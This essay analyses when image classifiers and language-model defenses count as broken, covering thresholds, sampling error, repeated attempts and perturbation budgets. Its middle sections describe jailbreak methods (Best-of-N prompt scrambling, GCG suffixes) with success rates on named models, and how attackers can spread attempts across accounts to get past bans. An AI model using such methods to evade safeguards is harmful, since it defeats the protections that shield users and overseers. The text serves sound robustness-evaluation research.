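They tested the cascade network against a strong attack and reported the resulting accuracy of 15%, so their claim survived. But the defense still falls below the half-of-clean threshold unless the network's clean accuracy was below 30%. That is implausible, because their comparison network, which trained on single-step attacks without the new method, classified 92.3% of clean pictures correctly.

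The 2018 attack left Defense-GAN with 55% accuracy. This is above the threshold of half its clean accuracy, which can't exceed 50%. The later attack by Jalal and colleagues left 3%, which is below the threshold.

The threshold should be half of the defended model's own clean accuracy rather than half of an ordinary network's. The difference matters for adversarial training, the most trusted defense in the study by Athalye and colleagues, which kept 47% accuracy. The study's ordinary CIFAR-10 network has a clean accuracy of 95%, so using it would set the threshold at 47.5% and count adversarial training as broken by half a point. Adversarially trained networks usually classify well under 94% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, so 47% is enough to pass.

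Adversarial training therefore passes partly because it makes the model worse on clean pictures. In the extreme case, the program that always answers "frog" classifies 10% of both clean and attacked CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. No attack can break it under this threshold, because its accuracy never falls to 5%, half of its clean accuracy. A benchmark can avoid the problem by leaving out models with poor clean accuracy, or by reporting R and N separately.

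Some defenses were already below the half-of-clean threshold in their own papers. Under the strongest attack in its paper, random resizing and padding still correctly classified 32.8% of the originally correct pictures, well under half. Cascade adversarial training was below half at its claimed 16%, and PixelDefend's claimed 46% is just under half of the 95% that its underlying classifier achieves on clean pictures. If the threshold alone decided when a defense was broken, at least the first two would have been broken on the day they were published. Dating a break therefore also requires a new attack that lowers the accuracy below the claim.

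### Small losses

Sampling error can determine part of the margin that the claim threshold needs. If a model keeps accuracy R on n randomly chosen test pictures, the standard error is √(R(1 − R)/n), and about 95% of measurements fall within two standard errors of the true value. At 50% accuracy, two standard errors are 10 percentage points for 100 pictures, about 3 for 1,000, and 1 for the 10,000 pictures in the CIFAR-10 test set.

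On the CIFAR-10 networks, Na and colleagues ran their strongest attack on only 100 pictures, ten from each class, and counted how many needed a change larger than a given size to be misclassified. The 16% for cascade adversarial training therefore appears to mean 16 pictures out of 100. With a sample this small, the true accuracy could plausibly be from about 10% to 24%. The 15% that Athalye and colleagues found falls within that range, so it gives no reason to think the original figure was too high.

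The margin for sampling error doesn't apply when a new attack runs on the same model and the same pictures as the original evaluation. Every additional picture that fools the model is an error the first evaluation missed, rather than an effect of chance. Strictly, a single such picture refutes the reported figure for that test set. Sampling error matters only when estimating how the model would do on other pictures.

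If any such loss counts as a break, hardly any defense will last, because stronger attacks keep lowering the measured accuracy. Na and colleagues reported this in their own paper. They trained a network on MNIST with single-step adversarial training, then attacked the same network in three ways, each with a budget of 0.3. It kept 94.5% accuracy against a single-step attack and 60.2% against a multi-step attack. A third attack, which searched for the smallest change that would fool the network, failed on 46 of 100 images.

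Croce and Hein made this kind of test routine in 2020 with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each defense. They ran it on more than 50 published models and measured lower accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points. They described only some of these defenses as broken. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of image defenses, uses AutoAttack as its standard test, which makes results from different papers easier to compare. But a fixed set of attacks is not an adaptive attack, so someone who studied a high-scoring defense might still find an attack that lowers its accuracy further.

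A small loss of accuracy matters more when the claimed gain was small. Suppose a new attack lowers a defense's accuracy by 2 points. If the claimed accuracy was 50% and an unprotected network's is zero, 96% of the gain remains, and it would be odd to call the defense broken. Buckman and colleagues claimed a much smaller gain on MNIST, from 93.20% to 94.30%, which a 2-point loss would erase. Testing the two models on separate samples of 1,000 pictures would not reliably detect a gain of 1.1 points, since chance alone would often produce a gap that large. Athalye and colleagues did not test the MNIST figure, because Buckman and colleagues also claimed robustness on CIFAR-10.

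A fixed margin, such as 3 or 5 points, would treat large and small claims alike. The surviving share of the gain, G, is a better guide when C is well above B. When the two are close, small measurement errors change G a lot, and a careful reader would want more test images, or both models tested on the same images, before drawing a conclusion.

### Counting breaks across many defenses

It is hard to compare dozens of defenses by their claims or baselines, because the papers worked with different budgets and compared their models with different alternatives. Carlini and colleagues faced this problem when they built AutoAdvExBench. They started from 612,495 papers, nearly everything posted to a large public archive over ten years, and found 211 suitable papers that proposed a defense and released code. Most of the code still would not run after a few hours of work, often because it relied on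 outdated software. They ended up with 51 working implementations from 46 papers. The benchmark gives a language model a defense's code and 1,000 pictures, and the model has to return altered pictures that fool the defense. Every defense on a given dataset has the same budget, which is an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Carlini and colleagues would prefer not to use a threshold at all. They consider the most informative result to be a curve that shows the accuracy of every defense under attack, sorted from lowest to highest. A reader can use the curve to count how many defenses fell below 10%, 50%, or any other level. If a single number is absolutely necessary, they recommend either the average robust accuracy across all defenses or the number of defenses that fell below half of their clean accuracy.

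Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the models tested on the 51 defenses, brought the accuracy of 11 of them below half (a caption in the paper says 14). It lowered the defenses' average accuracy from 85.8% on unaltered pictures to 63.5%, while its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, lowered it to 67.2%. The improvement looks small when measured by average accuracy, where the difference is less than 4 points, but larger when measured by the number of defenses broken, which rose to 11 from either 6 or 9 (the paper gives both figures).

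Together, the two summaries also suggest that some defenses were partially broken. If the 11 defenses had average clean accuracy and all fell to zero, they would account for only 18.5 points of the 22.3-point fall in the average. In that case, some of the other 40 defenses must also have lost accuracy without reaching the halfway mark. The count omits these partial losses, and the average does not separate them from the larger ones.

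The half-of-clean threshold has two practical advantages. With 1,000 pictures, sampling error is about 3 points, so a defense that normally scores around 86% won't fall below 43% by chance. The benchmark's designers also don't have to decide what each of 46 papers claimed. But a defense can stay above the threshold without having resisted an attack. Before attacking each defense, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to turn it into a function that accepts a picture and returns class probabilities, and it managed this for only 31 of the 51. The other 20 kept their high accuracy because their code was hard to work with. None of the models broke any of the 16 defenses written in the first version of TensorFlow, an old programming library, because the models kept calling functions that this version doesn't have.

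Carlini and colleagues also assembled 24 defenses that had been rewritten as teaching exercises, with short, readable code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of these (75%). The exercises implement real defenses from the literature, so comparing this rate with the 11 of 51 gives some idea of how much harder messy code made the others to break. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the count of 11 doesn't show how many of the 51 a current model would break.

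A success in the benchmark isn't conclusive either. Carlini and colleagues write that it "should not be interpreted as a definitive break of that defense", because they may have chosen poor settings or used a simplified version. The benchmark's fixed budget can also exceed the limit within which a defense was claimed to be robust. For cascade adversarial training, that limit was 0.015. The benchmark would attack it with changes twice as large, so even a fall to 0% would not disprove the claim.

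## Repeated attempts, queries and computing cost

A defense that stops 99 of every 100 attempts can still fail against someone who makes 100 of them. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. It reaches 50% after 69 attempts and 95% after 299. One success is enough for an attacker who wants a single harmful answer or fraudulent login, so a 1% success rate per attempt may count as a break.

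### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that earlier failures don't change the odds of the next one. This is false if the attacker sends an identical input to a model that always gives the same answer, because every attempt then has the same result. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found this mistake in their own experiments. They had rewritten each harmful request as a code-completion task and sent it 100 times with the same wording and with the model's random word choice switched off. They reran everything with random word choice switched on, and now recommend counting how many of the responses differ before reporting a result for repeated attempts.

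The formula also fails when some requests are easier targets than others. An average success rate of 1% could mean that every request works 1% of the time, or that one request in 100 always works and the others never do. After 100 attempts per request, the attacker has succeeded on about 63% of requests in the first case and 1% in the second. The expected success rate is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k over the requests, where pᵢ is the chance that a single attempt at request i succeeds. This is never higher than the result of putting the average p into the formula.

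Zhang and colleagues' results show how large the difference can be. They compared two defenses for Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, using 100 harmful requests and making 100 attempts at each. SAGE instructs the model to judge a request before answering it. LlamaGuard-3-8B is a separate classifier that screens the request.

| Defense | Attempts stopped | Requests lost, if all had the same p | Requests actually lost |
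|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 99.8% | 18 of 100 | 12 of 100 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 95.6% | 99 of 100 | 10 of 100 |

LlamaGuard let through far more attempts than SAGE (roughly 440 against about 20), but on slightly fewer requests (10 against 12). Zhang and colleagues attribute SAGE's weakness to having the protected model write the verdict itself, with the same randomness as the rest of its answer, so each new attempt is another chance of a wrong verdict. They recommend a separate screening step that always gives the same verdict on the same text, though they didn't measure how much delay this would add or how many harmless requests it would refuse.

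### Best-of-N jailbreaking

An attacker can also vary the prompt between attempts. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, scrambled the letters of a harmful request, capitalized some at random and altered a few characters. They kept sending the model new random variations until it gave a harmful answer or they had made N attempts. They tested 159 requests, and people checked the answers that an automatic grader had flagged as harmful.

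Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain wording. The attack succeeded on 41% of them within 100 attempts and on 78% within 10,000. On GPT-4o it succeeded on 50% within 100 attempts, at a cost of $9, and on 89% within 10,000. On a version of Llama 3 with circuit breakers, a defense that trains the model to disrupt its own harmful answers, it succeeded on 52% within 10,000 attempts. With 500 attempts, changing the prompt succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as resending the same text, depending on the model.

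Success grew much more slowly than it would if all requests were equally hard. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 41% within 100 attempts would then mean a chance of about 0.5% per attempt, and 1,000 attempts would break more than 99% of the requests. In fact 22% were still unbroken after 10,000. Hughes and colleagues fitted a different curve, a power law:

−log(ASR) = aN^(−b)

ASR is the attack success rate, and a and b are constants fitted to each model. The two Claude figures imply that b is about 0.28, so making ten times as many attempts divides −log(ASR) by about 1.9. Curves fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the text results at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points, but they underestimated the success rate on the models that were easiest to break.

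Differences between requests can produce such a curve. After N attempts, the unbroken share is the average of (1 − p)^N over all requests, where p is a request's chance of success per attempt. The easy requests are broken early, leaving those with a very small p, so progress slows. Researchers dispute how far the curve can be trusted. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) argues that success does not follow a clean power law. Halder and colleagues had reported that progress speeds up again at large N, which *Escaping Alignment* attributes to the limited number of requests in the datasets. A finite list has a hardest request, and if every request has some chance of success, the unbroken share must eventually fall as fast as that request's (1 − p)^N.

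A success rate for an attack on a language model means little without the number of attempts. In data from Hughes and colleagues, the attack succeeded on 0.6%, 41% or 78% of requests to the same Claude model, depending on the number of attempts. Under a 50% threshold, the model would count as broken only at the last figure. Hughes and colleagues also suggest that the attack may eventually succeed on any request, but their data can't establish this, because some requests might have no chance of success.

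### Scoring a randomized defense

Some image defenses make random choices each time they classify a picture, so the same attacked picture may fool the model on one run and fail on the next. Researchers have to decide how many runs to make and how many the attacker must win. The table gives the chance that an attacked picture counts as a success under four rules, first for a picture that fools the model on 80% of runs and then for one that fools it on 30%.

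| Rule for success | p = 0.8 | p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong in a single run | 80% | 30% |
| Wrong in all ten runs, p^10 | 11% | Below 0.001% |
| Wrong in at least six of ten runs | 97% | 5% |
| Wrong in any of ten runs, 1 − (1 − p)^10 | Above 99.99% | 97% |

Each column has the same picture and defense in every row, so a researcher could report either an 11% chance of success or near-certain success for the picture in the middle column.

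The all-ten rule, which counts a picture as correctly classified if the model gets it right at least once in ten runs, favors the defense most. Athalye and colleagues applied it to two of the ICLR 2018 defenses. Stochastic activation pruning had 0% accuracy under their ordinary scoring and less than 10% under the all-ten rule. Random resizing and padding, by Xie and colleagues, had 0% accuracy under both, and the model gave the attacker's chosen label every time. If an attack were equally likely to succeed on every picture, it would need about a 99% chance of success per run to win all ten runs on 90% of pictures. The attacks were therefore reliable, and both defenses count as broken under any of the four rules.

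The any-of-ten rule is appropriate when an attacker can keep resubmitting an input. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call the weakness of randomized defenses to repeated attempts the Nag Factor, after children who ask until a parent gives in. If a randomized classifier labels a picture correctly with probability p, it labels it correctly N times in a row with probability p^N. A version with the random choices fixed in advance has the same average accuracy on one submission, but it gives the same answer every time, so resubmitting the picture gains the attacker nothing.

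Lucas and colleagues limit this argument to situations where queries are cheap and carry little risk. The argument also applies only to an attacker who resends the same input. Fixing the random choices does not stop an attacker who changes the input each time, as in Best-of-N jailbreaking.

The right rule depends on what the attacker needs. Hughes and colleagues found that a prompt that had already worked produced a harmful answer only about 20% of the time when sent again. Such a prompt has about a one in ten million chance of succeeding under the all-ten rule and an 89% chance under the any-of-ten rule. The any-of-ten rule makes sense for harmful instructions, because the attacker can save the one useful answer. The all-ten rule is more relevant to an attacker who has to fool a car's camera in frame after frame.

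### Diffusion purification

The choice of rule can decide whether a diffusion purification defense counts as broken. DiffPure, the best-known version, adds random noise to a picture, then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy pictures into clean ones. The noise is meant to mask the attacker's changes. Nie and colleagues, who proposed DiffPure in 2022, reported 71.29% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Lee and Kim lowered this to 51.13%, and *ADBM* (2024) lowered it to 45.83% with an attack that took more steps and averaged the gradient over more random runs.

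*DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) ran every attacked picture through the defense ten times and reported both the average accuracy over the ten runs and the share of pictures the model got right in all ten. The second measure corresponds to the any-of-ten rule for the attacker. The table gives their results for DiffPure at a budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Average over ten runs | Right in all ten runs |
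|---|---|---|
| None | 90.98% | 76.56% |
| Standard gradient attack, averaged over random runs | 52.73% | 31.05% |
| DiffHammer | 42.54% | 22.66% |

Even without an attack (first row), the model misclassified 23% of the pictures at least once in ten runs. The fair comparison for the 22.66% in the last row is therefore the first row's 76.56%. Comparing it with the usual clean accuracy of 90.98% would attribute to the attack errors that the defense makes without it.

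Under the standard attack, whether the defense counts as broken depends on the scoring rule. Its average accuracy is 52.73%, above the threshold of half its clean accuracy (45.5%), so it passes. On the all-ten measure, its accuracy is 31.05%, below the corresponding threshold of 38.3%, so it fails. DiffHammer brings it below the threshold on both measures by looking for random runs that share a weakness and concentrating on those, because gradients from the other runs can cancel out the useful ones.

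*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) corrected errors in how earlier attacks computed gradients through the diffusion model. It tested its attack on DiffPure with ten purifications of each picture. DiffPure's accuracy was 17.19% if a single wrong answer in the ten counted as a success for the attack, and 39.45% under a majority vote, in which the defense gives the most common label. MimicDiffusion, a later defense with a claimed accuracy of 92.67%, kept 2.73% under the one-wrong-answer rule and 25.78% under majority vote, with 128 purifications per picture.

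The published defenses purify a picture once, so the majority-vote figures aren't really scores for them. Voting makes a new defense that takes ten or 128 times as much computation to run. Kassis and colleagues propose voting as a repair, and later in the same paper they use an attack that reduces DiffPure to about 3% accuracy under majority vote. That attack replaces the ℓ∞ limit with a measure of visual similarity, so it doesn't refute a claim made for an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

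Wang and colleagues chose ten tries with a login system in mind that blocks the attacker after about ten failures. Kassis and colleagues also object that people who send spam or phishing messages can often retry as many times as they like. But with unlimited tries, any picture with a nonzero chance of being misclassified eventually will be, so every such defense counts as broken, even against unaltered pictures. The any-of-k rule therefore needs a stated k. Wang and colleagues advise defenders to estimate how often an attacker could resubmit and to test with at least that many runs.

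Researchers disagree about whether the randomness in these defenses helps. Lucas and colleagues held DiffPure's noise fixed and still measured 67% robust accuracy, against 88% with fresh noise each time. They concluded that most of the protection comes from the denoising. But *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024), which gave the attacker full knowledge of the random choices, found that the denoising did little to remove the attacker's changes. It attributes the robustness to randomness that hides effective directions of attack. The second account looks more plausible, because later attacks left robust accuracy far below 88%, which suggests that Lucas and colleagues' attack was too weak to measure what the denoising could do.

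### Does it count if an attack is expensive?

The defense by Xie and colleagues enlarges a 299 × 299 pixel picture to a random size below 331 × 331 and places it at a random position in a 331 × 331 frame, which allows 12,528 combinations. They had considered a stronger attack that would cover many more of these combinations. According to Athalye and colleagues, they dismissed it as "computationally impossible" and added that it "may not even converge". Computing the gradient for every combination at each step would be very slow. Athalye and colleagues instead averaged over a random sample at each step, which was enough to break the defense.

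PixelDefend had also ruled out an attack on the whole system, partly because of the computation required, and Athalye and colleagues got around this with an approximate gradient. Both papers estimated the computation for only one way of attacking, and such an estimate holds only until someone finds a way that needs less. The same happened with diffusion purification, where Wang and colleagues avoided roughly nine-tenths of the gradient computation with a shortcut that made their attack only slightly weaker.

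Complexity can still delay a break. BaRT, a defense from 2019, uses 25 kinds of random transformation, each with random settings. cleverhans' *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (2022) reports that BaRT took three years to break and attributes the delay to this complexity. But Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, found that most defenses of this kind have too little randomness to withstand even standard attacks, so breaking them doesn't require heavy computation.

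Like Athalye and colleagues, Nasr and colleagues object to capping the attacker's computing power when testing defenses for language models. They say they want to know whether a defense works, not how hard it is to break. They accept that a defense can be secure because breaking it would take more computation than current technology can deliver, but they don't think this applies to a defense that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours.

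One can object that a defense is useful if it forces attackers to make thousands of attempts, and that calling it broken hides this. Attackers have budgets, and a company can limit queries, charge for them, and ban accounts that repeatedly send suspicious requests. GCG, a widely used method that searches for a string of text to add to a harmful request, takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce a string of 20 tokens (words or word fragments). A company would probably notice that many queries.

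The objection that an attack needs too many queries is much stronger than the objection that it needs too much computing time. Queries go through the defender's system, so the defender can count them and cut them off. An attacker with a copy of the model computes on their own machines, where the defender can't see or limit the work. A query limit can therefore be part of a reasonable threat model if the paper states it and the service enforces it, but a limit on computing time is only a guess about how much computing the attacker is willing to do.

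Even an enforced limit on attempts may protect less than it seems to. Suppose that each attempt succeeds 1% of the time and that the company bans an account after five failures. One account gives the attacker about a 5% chance of success, but twenty accounts allow 100 attempts and give about a 63% chance, the same as 100 attempts without a ban. The attacker now has to pay for accounts as well as queries. If an attempt costs c on average and succeeds with probability p, the expected cost of a first success is c/p, and the attack is worthwhile if success is worth more than that. The ban helps if accounts are expensive or hard to obtain, which a test of the model alone can't establish.

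### The comparison with cryptography

Cryptographers also assume limits on the attacker's computing power. Nasr and colleagues note that formal definitions of security usually cover all attackers within some computational limit, such as a running time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. For a particular cipher or hash function, cryptographers commonly compare an attack with exhaustive search or another generic method that works on any design of the same size. An attack that needs less work counts as a break, even if it still requires too much computation to run in practice.

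SHA-1, a hash function that reduces any file to a 160-bit fingerprint, is the standard example of a system regarded as broken before anyone could break it in practice. Finding two files with the same fingerprint should be infeasible, and a generic search takes about 2^80 operations. In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu described an attack that needed fewer than 2^69, about two thousand times less work. The attack was still too large to carry out at the time, but cryptographers regarded SHA-1 as broken. Researchers at CWI Amsterdam and Google published the first actual pair of such files twelve years later, in 2017.

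The comparison with cryptography supports Athalye and Nasr's side in one respect, since cryptographers don't excuse a weakness because the attack takes too much computation today. But the cryptographers' rule works because they all accept the computation needed for a generic search as the standard. Image defenses have no useful equivalent. Trying every permitted version of a picture would take more computation than any attack anyone has ever run, so the rule would exclude no attacks.

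For language models, a more natural standard is the number of queries and amount of computing needed to resend the plain request until it works. A defense paper could also set its own standard, for example by claiming that an attacker needs at least 10,000 queries per success. An attack that needed only 1,000 would refute that claim, even if the service banned every account after ten queries.

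## Attacks that use a different perturbation budget

An attacker with unlimited queries and computing time still has to keep each change within the perturbation budget, if the defense's paper sets one. Attack papers often go outside it in one of three ways. The attacker may use the same distance measure with a larger ε, such as 16/255 when the claim was for 8/255. They may switch to another distance, such as ℓ2 when the claim was for ℓ∞. Or they may rotate the picture, recolor it or paste a patch onto it. Such distances are poor measures of how different the result looks after these changes.

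An attack that succeeds at a larger ε than the defense was claimed to withstand doesn't refute the claim. A defense that keeps 10% accuracy at 16/255 could still keep the claimed 80% at 8/255. The attack only shows that the protection doesn't extend to 16/255.

An attack that succeeds under a different distance usually doesn't refute the claim either, but budgets can overlap. For example, a defense may claim robustness to ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. An ℓ2 change of 0.3 cannot change any pixel by more than 0.3, so an attack that succeeds at this size counts against the claim. An attack with an ℓ2 change of 1.5 counts only if no pixel changes by more than 0.3, which depends on whether the change is spread over the whole picture or concentrated on a few pixels. To tell whether an attack refutes the claim, one has to measure its successful changes in the distance that the claim used.

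The ℓ∞ or ℓ2 size of a rotation, recoloring or patch is a poor guide to how large the change looks to people. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that shifting most pictures by one pixel looks subtle to a person but is a large change by either measure. Attacks of this kind can refute a claim that a defense makes a model robust in general, but not a claim about small ℓ∞ changes. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing such general claims with rotations, shifts and everyday image corruptions. Shifts are easy to test thoroughly. If the attacker may move the picture by up to three pixels in each direction, a researcher can try all 49 positions without a gradient.

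### Accuracy at every budget

A curve of robust accuracy against ε shows how a defense behaves across perturbation budgets, which accuracy at a single ε does not. The curve starts at clean accuracy when ε = 0 and can never rise as ε grows, because a larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows.

The curve also has to end at zero unless the classifier gives every input the same label. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 1 lets the attacker replace the picture with any other picture. Whatever the true label is, the attacker can then submit a picture that the classifier labels differently.

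In practice, accuracy falls at much smaller budgets. A budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every picture grey, which is the argument that showed Sabre's figure was impossible. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) had already used this argument in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* against a paper by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, which reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7.

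Testing an attack far outside the budget is therefore a way to check that the attack works. If an attack fails with no limit on how much it can change the picture, something is wrong with the attack, and its failure at 8/255 is no evidence that the defense works. Carlini and colleagues advise researchers to extend the curve until accuracy reaches zero, and to suspect the attack if accuracy rises as the budget grows. For an attack with no limit, they recommend reporting the median change it needed, since its success rate should always be 100%.

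An attack that succeeds well below the allowed perturbation size disproves more than the paper's claim. Suppose a paper claims 80% accuracy at 8/255 and an attack reduces accuracy to 20% at 4/255. Accuracy at 8/255 can't be higher than 20%, so the claim is false. A weaker claim of 80% at 6/255 or 5/255 would be false too. The attack on the LID detector in the ICLR 2018 study may be a real example. If the study's appendix gives the budget correctly, the detector failed at half the perturbation size the study used to score it.

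The choice of ε can also decide which of two defenses looks better. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, trained a separate generative model for each digit and classified a picture by which model explained it best. One version first rounded every pixel to 0 or 1. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 this version did worse than the network of Mądry and colleagues, but at 0.35 it did better, because that network was trained for 0.3 and its accuracy drops sharply at slightly larger budgets. A curve of accuracy against ε shows this reversal, which accuracy at a single ε would miss. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) plots a curve for each of three distances.

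### Adversarial training and its ℓ∞ claim

The network of Mądry and colleagues is the best-known example of a defense that withstood attacks inside its budget and failed outside it. Their method is the form of adversarial training that later papers use as a baseline. They chose the network's weights θ to solve

minimize over θ: the average over pictures x with labels y of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

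L measures how wrong the network is, and δ is the attacker's change. The inner maximization is an attack, and the outer minimization trains the network to withstand it. If the resulting loss is close to zero, no permitted change fools the network.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD is the standard gradient-following attack, started from a random point. After each step, it moves any pixel that has changed too much back to the limit. To check whether PGD was missing much worse changes, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several pictures. The final errors were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better, but they did not prove this, and the conjecture does not cover other kinds of attack.

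On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, their network classified 98.8% of clean digits correctly and 89.3% under their strongest attack. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255, the figures were 87.3% and 45.8%. They released the code and publicly challenged other researchers to do better.

Thresholding explains part of the MNIST result. Mądry and colleagues found that their network used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer, and that each of those three had become a brightness threshold. A dark pixel stays below the threshold even after a change of 0.3, so the change doesn't affect the rest of the network. Rounding MNIST pixels to 0 or 1, as Sabre's second version did, works in much the same way. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that this rounding gives a network similar ℓ∞ robustness without adversarial training.

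### The attacks from outside the budget

Four months after the paper appeared, Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, argued that the challenge's ℓ∞ limit was unrealistic. They used an attack called EAD, which looks for a picture x that minimizes

c · f(x) + β‖x − x₀‖₁ + ‖x − x₀‖₂²

Here x₀ is the original picture, and f is large until the network gives a wrong answer with a chosen margin of confidence. The ℓ1 distance ‖x − x₀‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, and penalizing it favors large changes to a few pixels over small changes to many. Sharma and Chen made their altered pictures using three undefended networks, then tested them on the defended one.

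At a high confidence margin, 99.6% of EAD's pictures fooled the defended network. But their average ℓ∞ change was 0.999, well above the allowed 0.3, so in a typical picture at least one pixel had changed from black to white or from white to black. PGD also reached 99.9% with a budget of 0.8. Sharma and Chen argue that EAD's pictures look less distorted because the total change is much smaller.

That argument is weaker than the success rate suggests. The EAD pictures they show for this comparison come from a lower confidence margin, at which only 39.9% of attempts succeeded. At the setting with 99.6% success, the average ℓ2 change was 5.8. Mądry and colleagues had shown digits with ℓ2 changes of up to 4 and said these could confuse a person. Some of the successful pictures at the 99.6% setting may therefore no longer clearly show the original digit.

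One of Sharma and Chen's weaker attacks stayed mostly inside the budget, with an average ℓ∞ change of 0.156 across its successful examples. It fooled the network 1.8% of the time, far below the 10.7% error rate that Mądry and colleagues had already reported.

Schott and colleagues tested the same defense in 2018 under ℓ2 distance and ℓ0 distance, which counts the changed pixels. Several of their attacks used the network's predictions but not its gradients. One added black and white specks until the network misclassified the image, then removed them one at a time for as long as the image stayed misclassified. Under both distances, the changes needed to fool the defended network were as small as those needed to fool an undefended one.

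Gilmer and colleagues ignored distance. They changed only the background of each digit, defined as the pixels more than two steps from any bright pixel, and reduced accuracy to 0%. They also drew a line at a random angle across the digit, using no knowledge of the network, and caused an error after a median of six tries.

| Test of the MNIST network | Size of the change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' strongest PGD attack | ℓ∞ up to 0.3 | 89.3% accuracy |
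| Best later figure cited by Schott and colleagues in 2018 | ℓ∞ up to 0.3 | 88.79% accuracy |
| Sharma and Chen, EAD | Average ℓ∞ of 0.999 | 99.6% attack success |
| Schott and colleagues | Small in ℓ2 or ℓ0 | No harder to fool than undefended networks |
| Gilmer and colleagues, background changes | Large in every ℓp distance | 0% accuracy |

### Was it ever broken?

Under ℓ∞, the defense's accuracy under attack fell only from 89.3% to 88.79%, a difference of about 50 of the 10,000 test digits. Strictly speaking, this refutes the original figure, but as of July 2018 Gilmer and colleagues still described the defense as unbroken under the ℓ∞ rules, despite many attempts. Its CIFAR-10 figure also held up in the ICLR 2018 study.

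Carlini and colleagues cite Sharma and Chen's paper as an example of useful work that deliberately steps outside a defense's threat model, and under their rule it is not a break. Mądry and Tsipras, who co-wrote the defense paper, helped write that advice, as did Brendel and Rauber, who had attacked the defense with Schott, which makes favoritism less likely.

Later tests did refute one claim by Mądry and colleagues, that their MNIST network had "quite good accuracy" under ℓ2 changes as large as 4.5, which they had measured with PGD. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found that training against ℓ∞ attacks on MNIST causes a network to mask its gradients from attacks that use other distances. The brightness thresholds probably explain this, since a pixel well below the threshold has no gradient for PGD to follow, but a large enough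 change will push it over. The ℓ2 attacks of Schott and colleagues, some of which needed no gradient, therefore count as a break of this secondary claim.

Schott and colleagues set a higher standard. They would call MNIST solved only when a model reaches 99% accuracy and the images that fool it also look ambiguous to people. The defense missed that standard even without an attack, because its accuracy on unaltered images was 98.8%. The standard is a reasonable research goal but a poor test of whether the defense is broken, because Mądry and colleagues never claimed to have met it.

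Expecting one model to withstand attacks under every distance measure may also be unfair. Tramèr and Boneh show this with a simple task in which the label is +1 or −1. One feature equals the label most of the time. Each of d other features weakly predicts the label. These features are drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of η when the label is +1 or −η when it is −1, where η is proportional to 1/√d.

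A classifier that relies on the single strong feature withstands any ℓ∞ change smaller than 1, but an ℓ1 attacker can use the whole budget on that feature and flip it. A classifier that adds up the weak features withstands much larger ℓ1 changes, but an ℓ∞ attacker can shift every weak feature by 2η, a tiny amount when d is large, and reverse their sum. Tramèr and Boneh prove that with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η and an ℓ1 budget of 2, any classifier's error rates under the two attacks average at least 50%, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

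The conflict seems milder for real pictures, which are more complex. Training against several kinds of change usually lowered the accuracy of Tramèr and Boneh's models by 5 to 10 points compared with training against each kind alone. The result was again worse on MNIST, where a network trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together kept only 52% accuracy against attacks that use no gradients. So the 2017 network's robustness to ℓ∞ attacks could be part of the reason it is weak against ℓ1 attacks.

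### Certified defenses

Mądry and colleagues' figure is an upper bound, which a better attack could lower. A certified defense also provides a lower bound. For each picture, it tries to prove that the model gives the same answer to every picture within distance ε, and it certifies the answer if the proof succeeds. No attack inside the budget can change a certified answer if the proof is right and the code implements it correctly.

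One way to do this is interval bound propagation. Assuming each pixel can change by up to ε, the defense calculates how much each value in the first layer could change, then the second, and so on to the output. If no change within the calculated output ranges would alter the predicted label, the defense certifies the picture. The estimate is cautious because it allows for combinations of changes that no real picture would produce.

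Randomized smoothing takes another approach. It classifies many copies of the picture with random noise added and returns the most common label. In the version by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), the certified ℓ2 radius is

r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is a cautious estimate of the share of noisy copies that get the winning label, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 90%, the radius is 0.64. With p = 99% it is 1.16. Because p comes from a sample, the certificate holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

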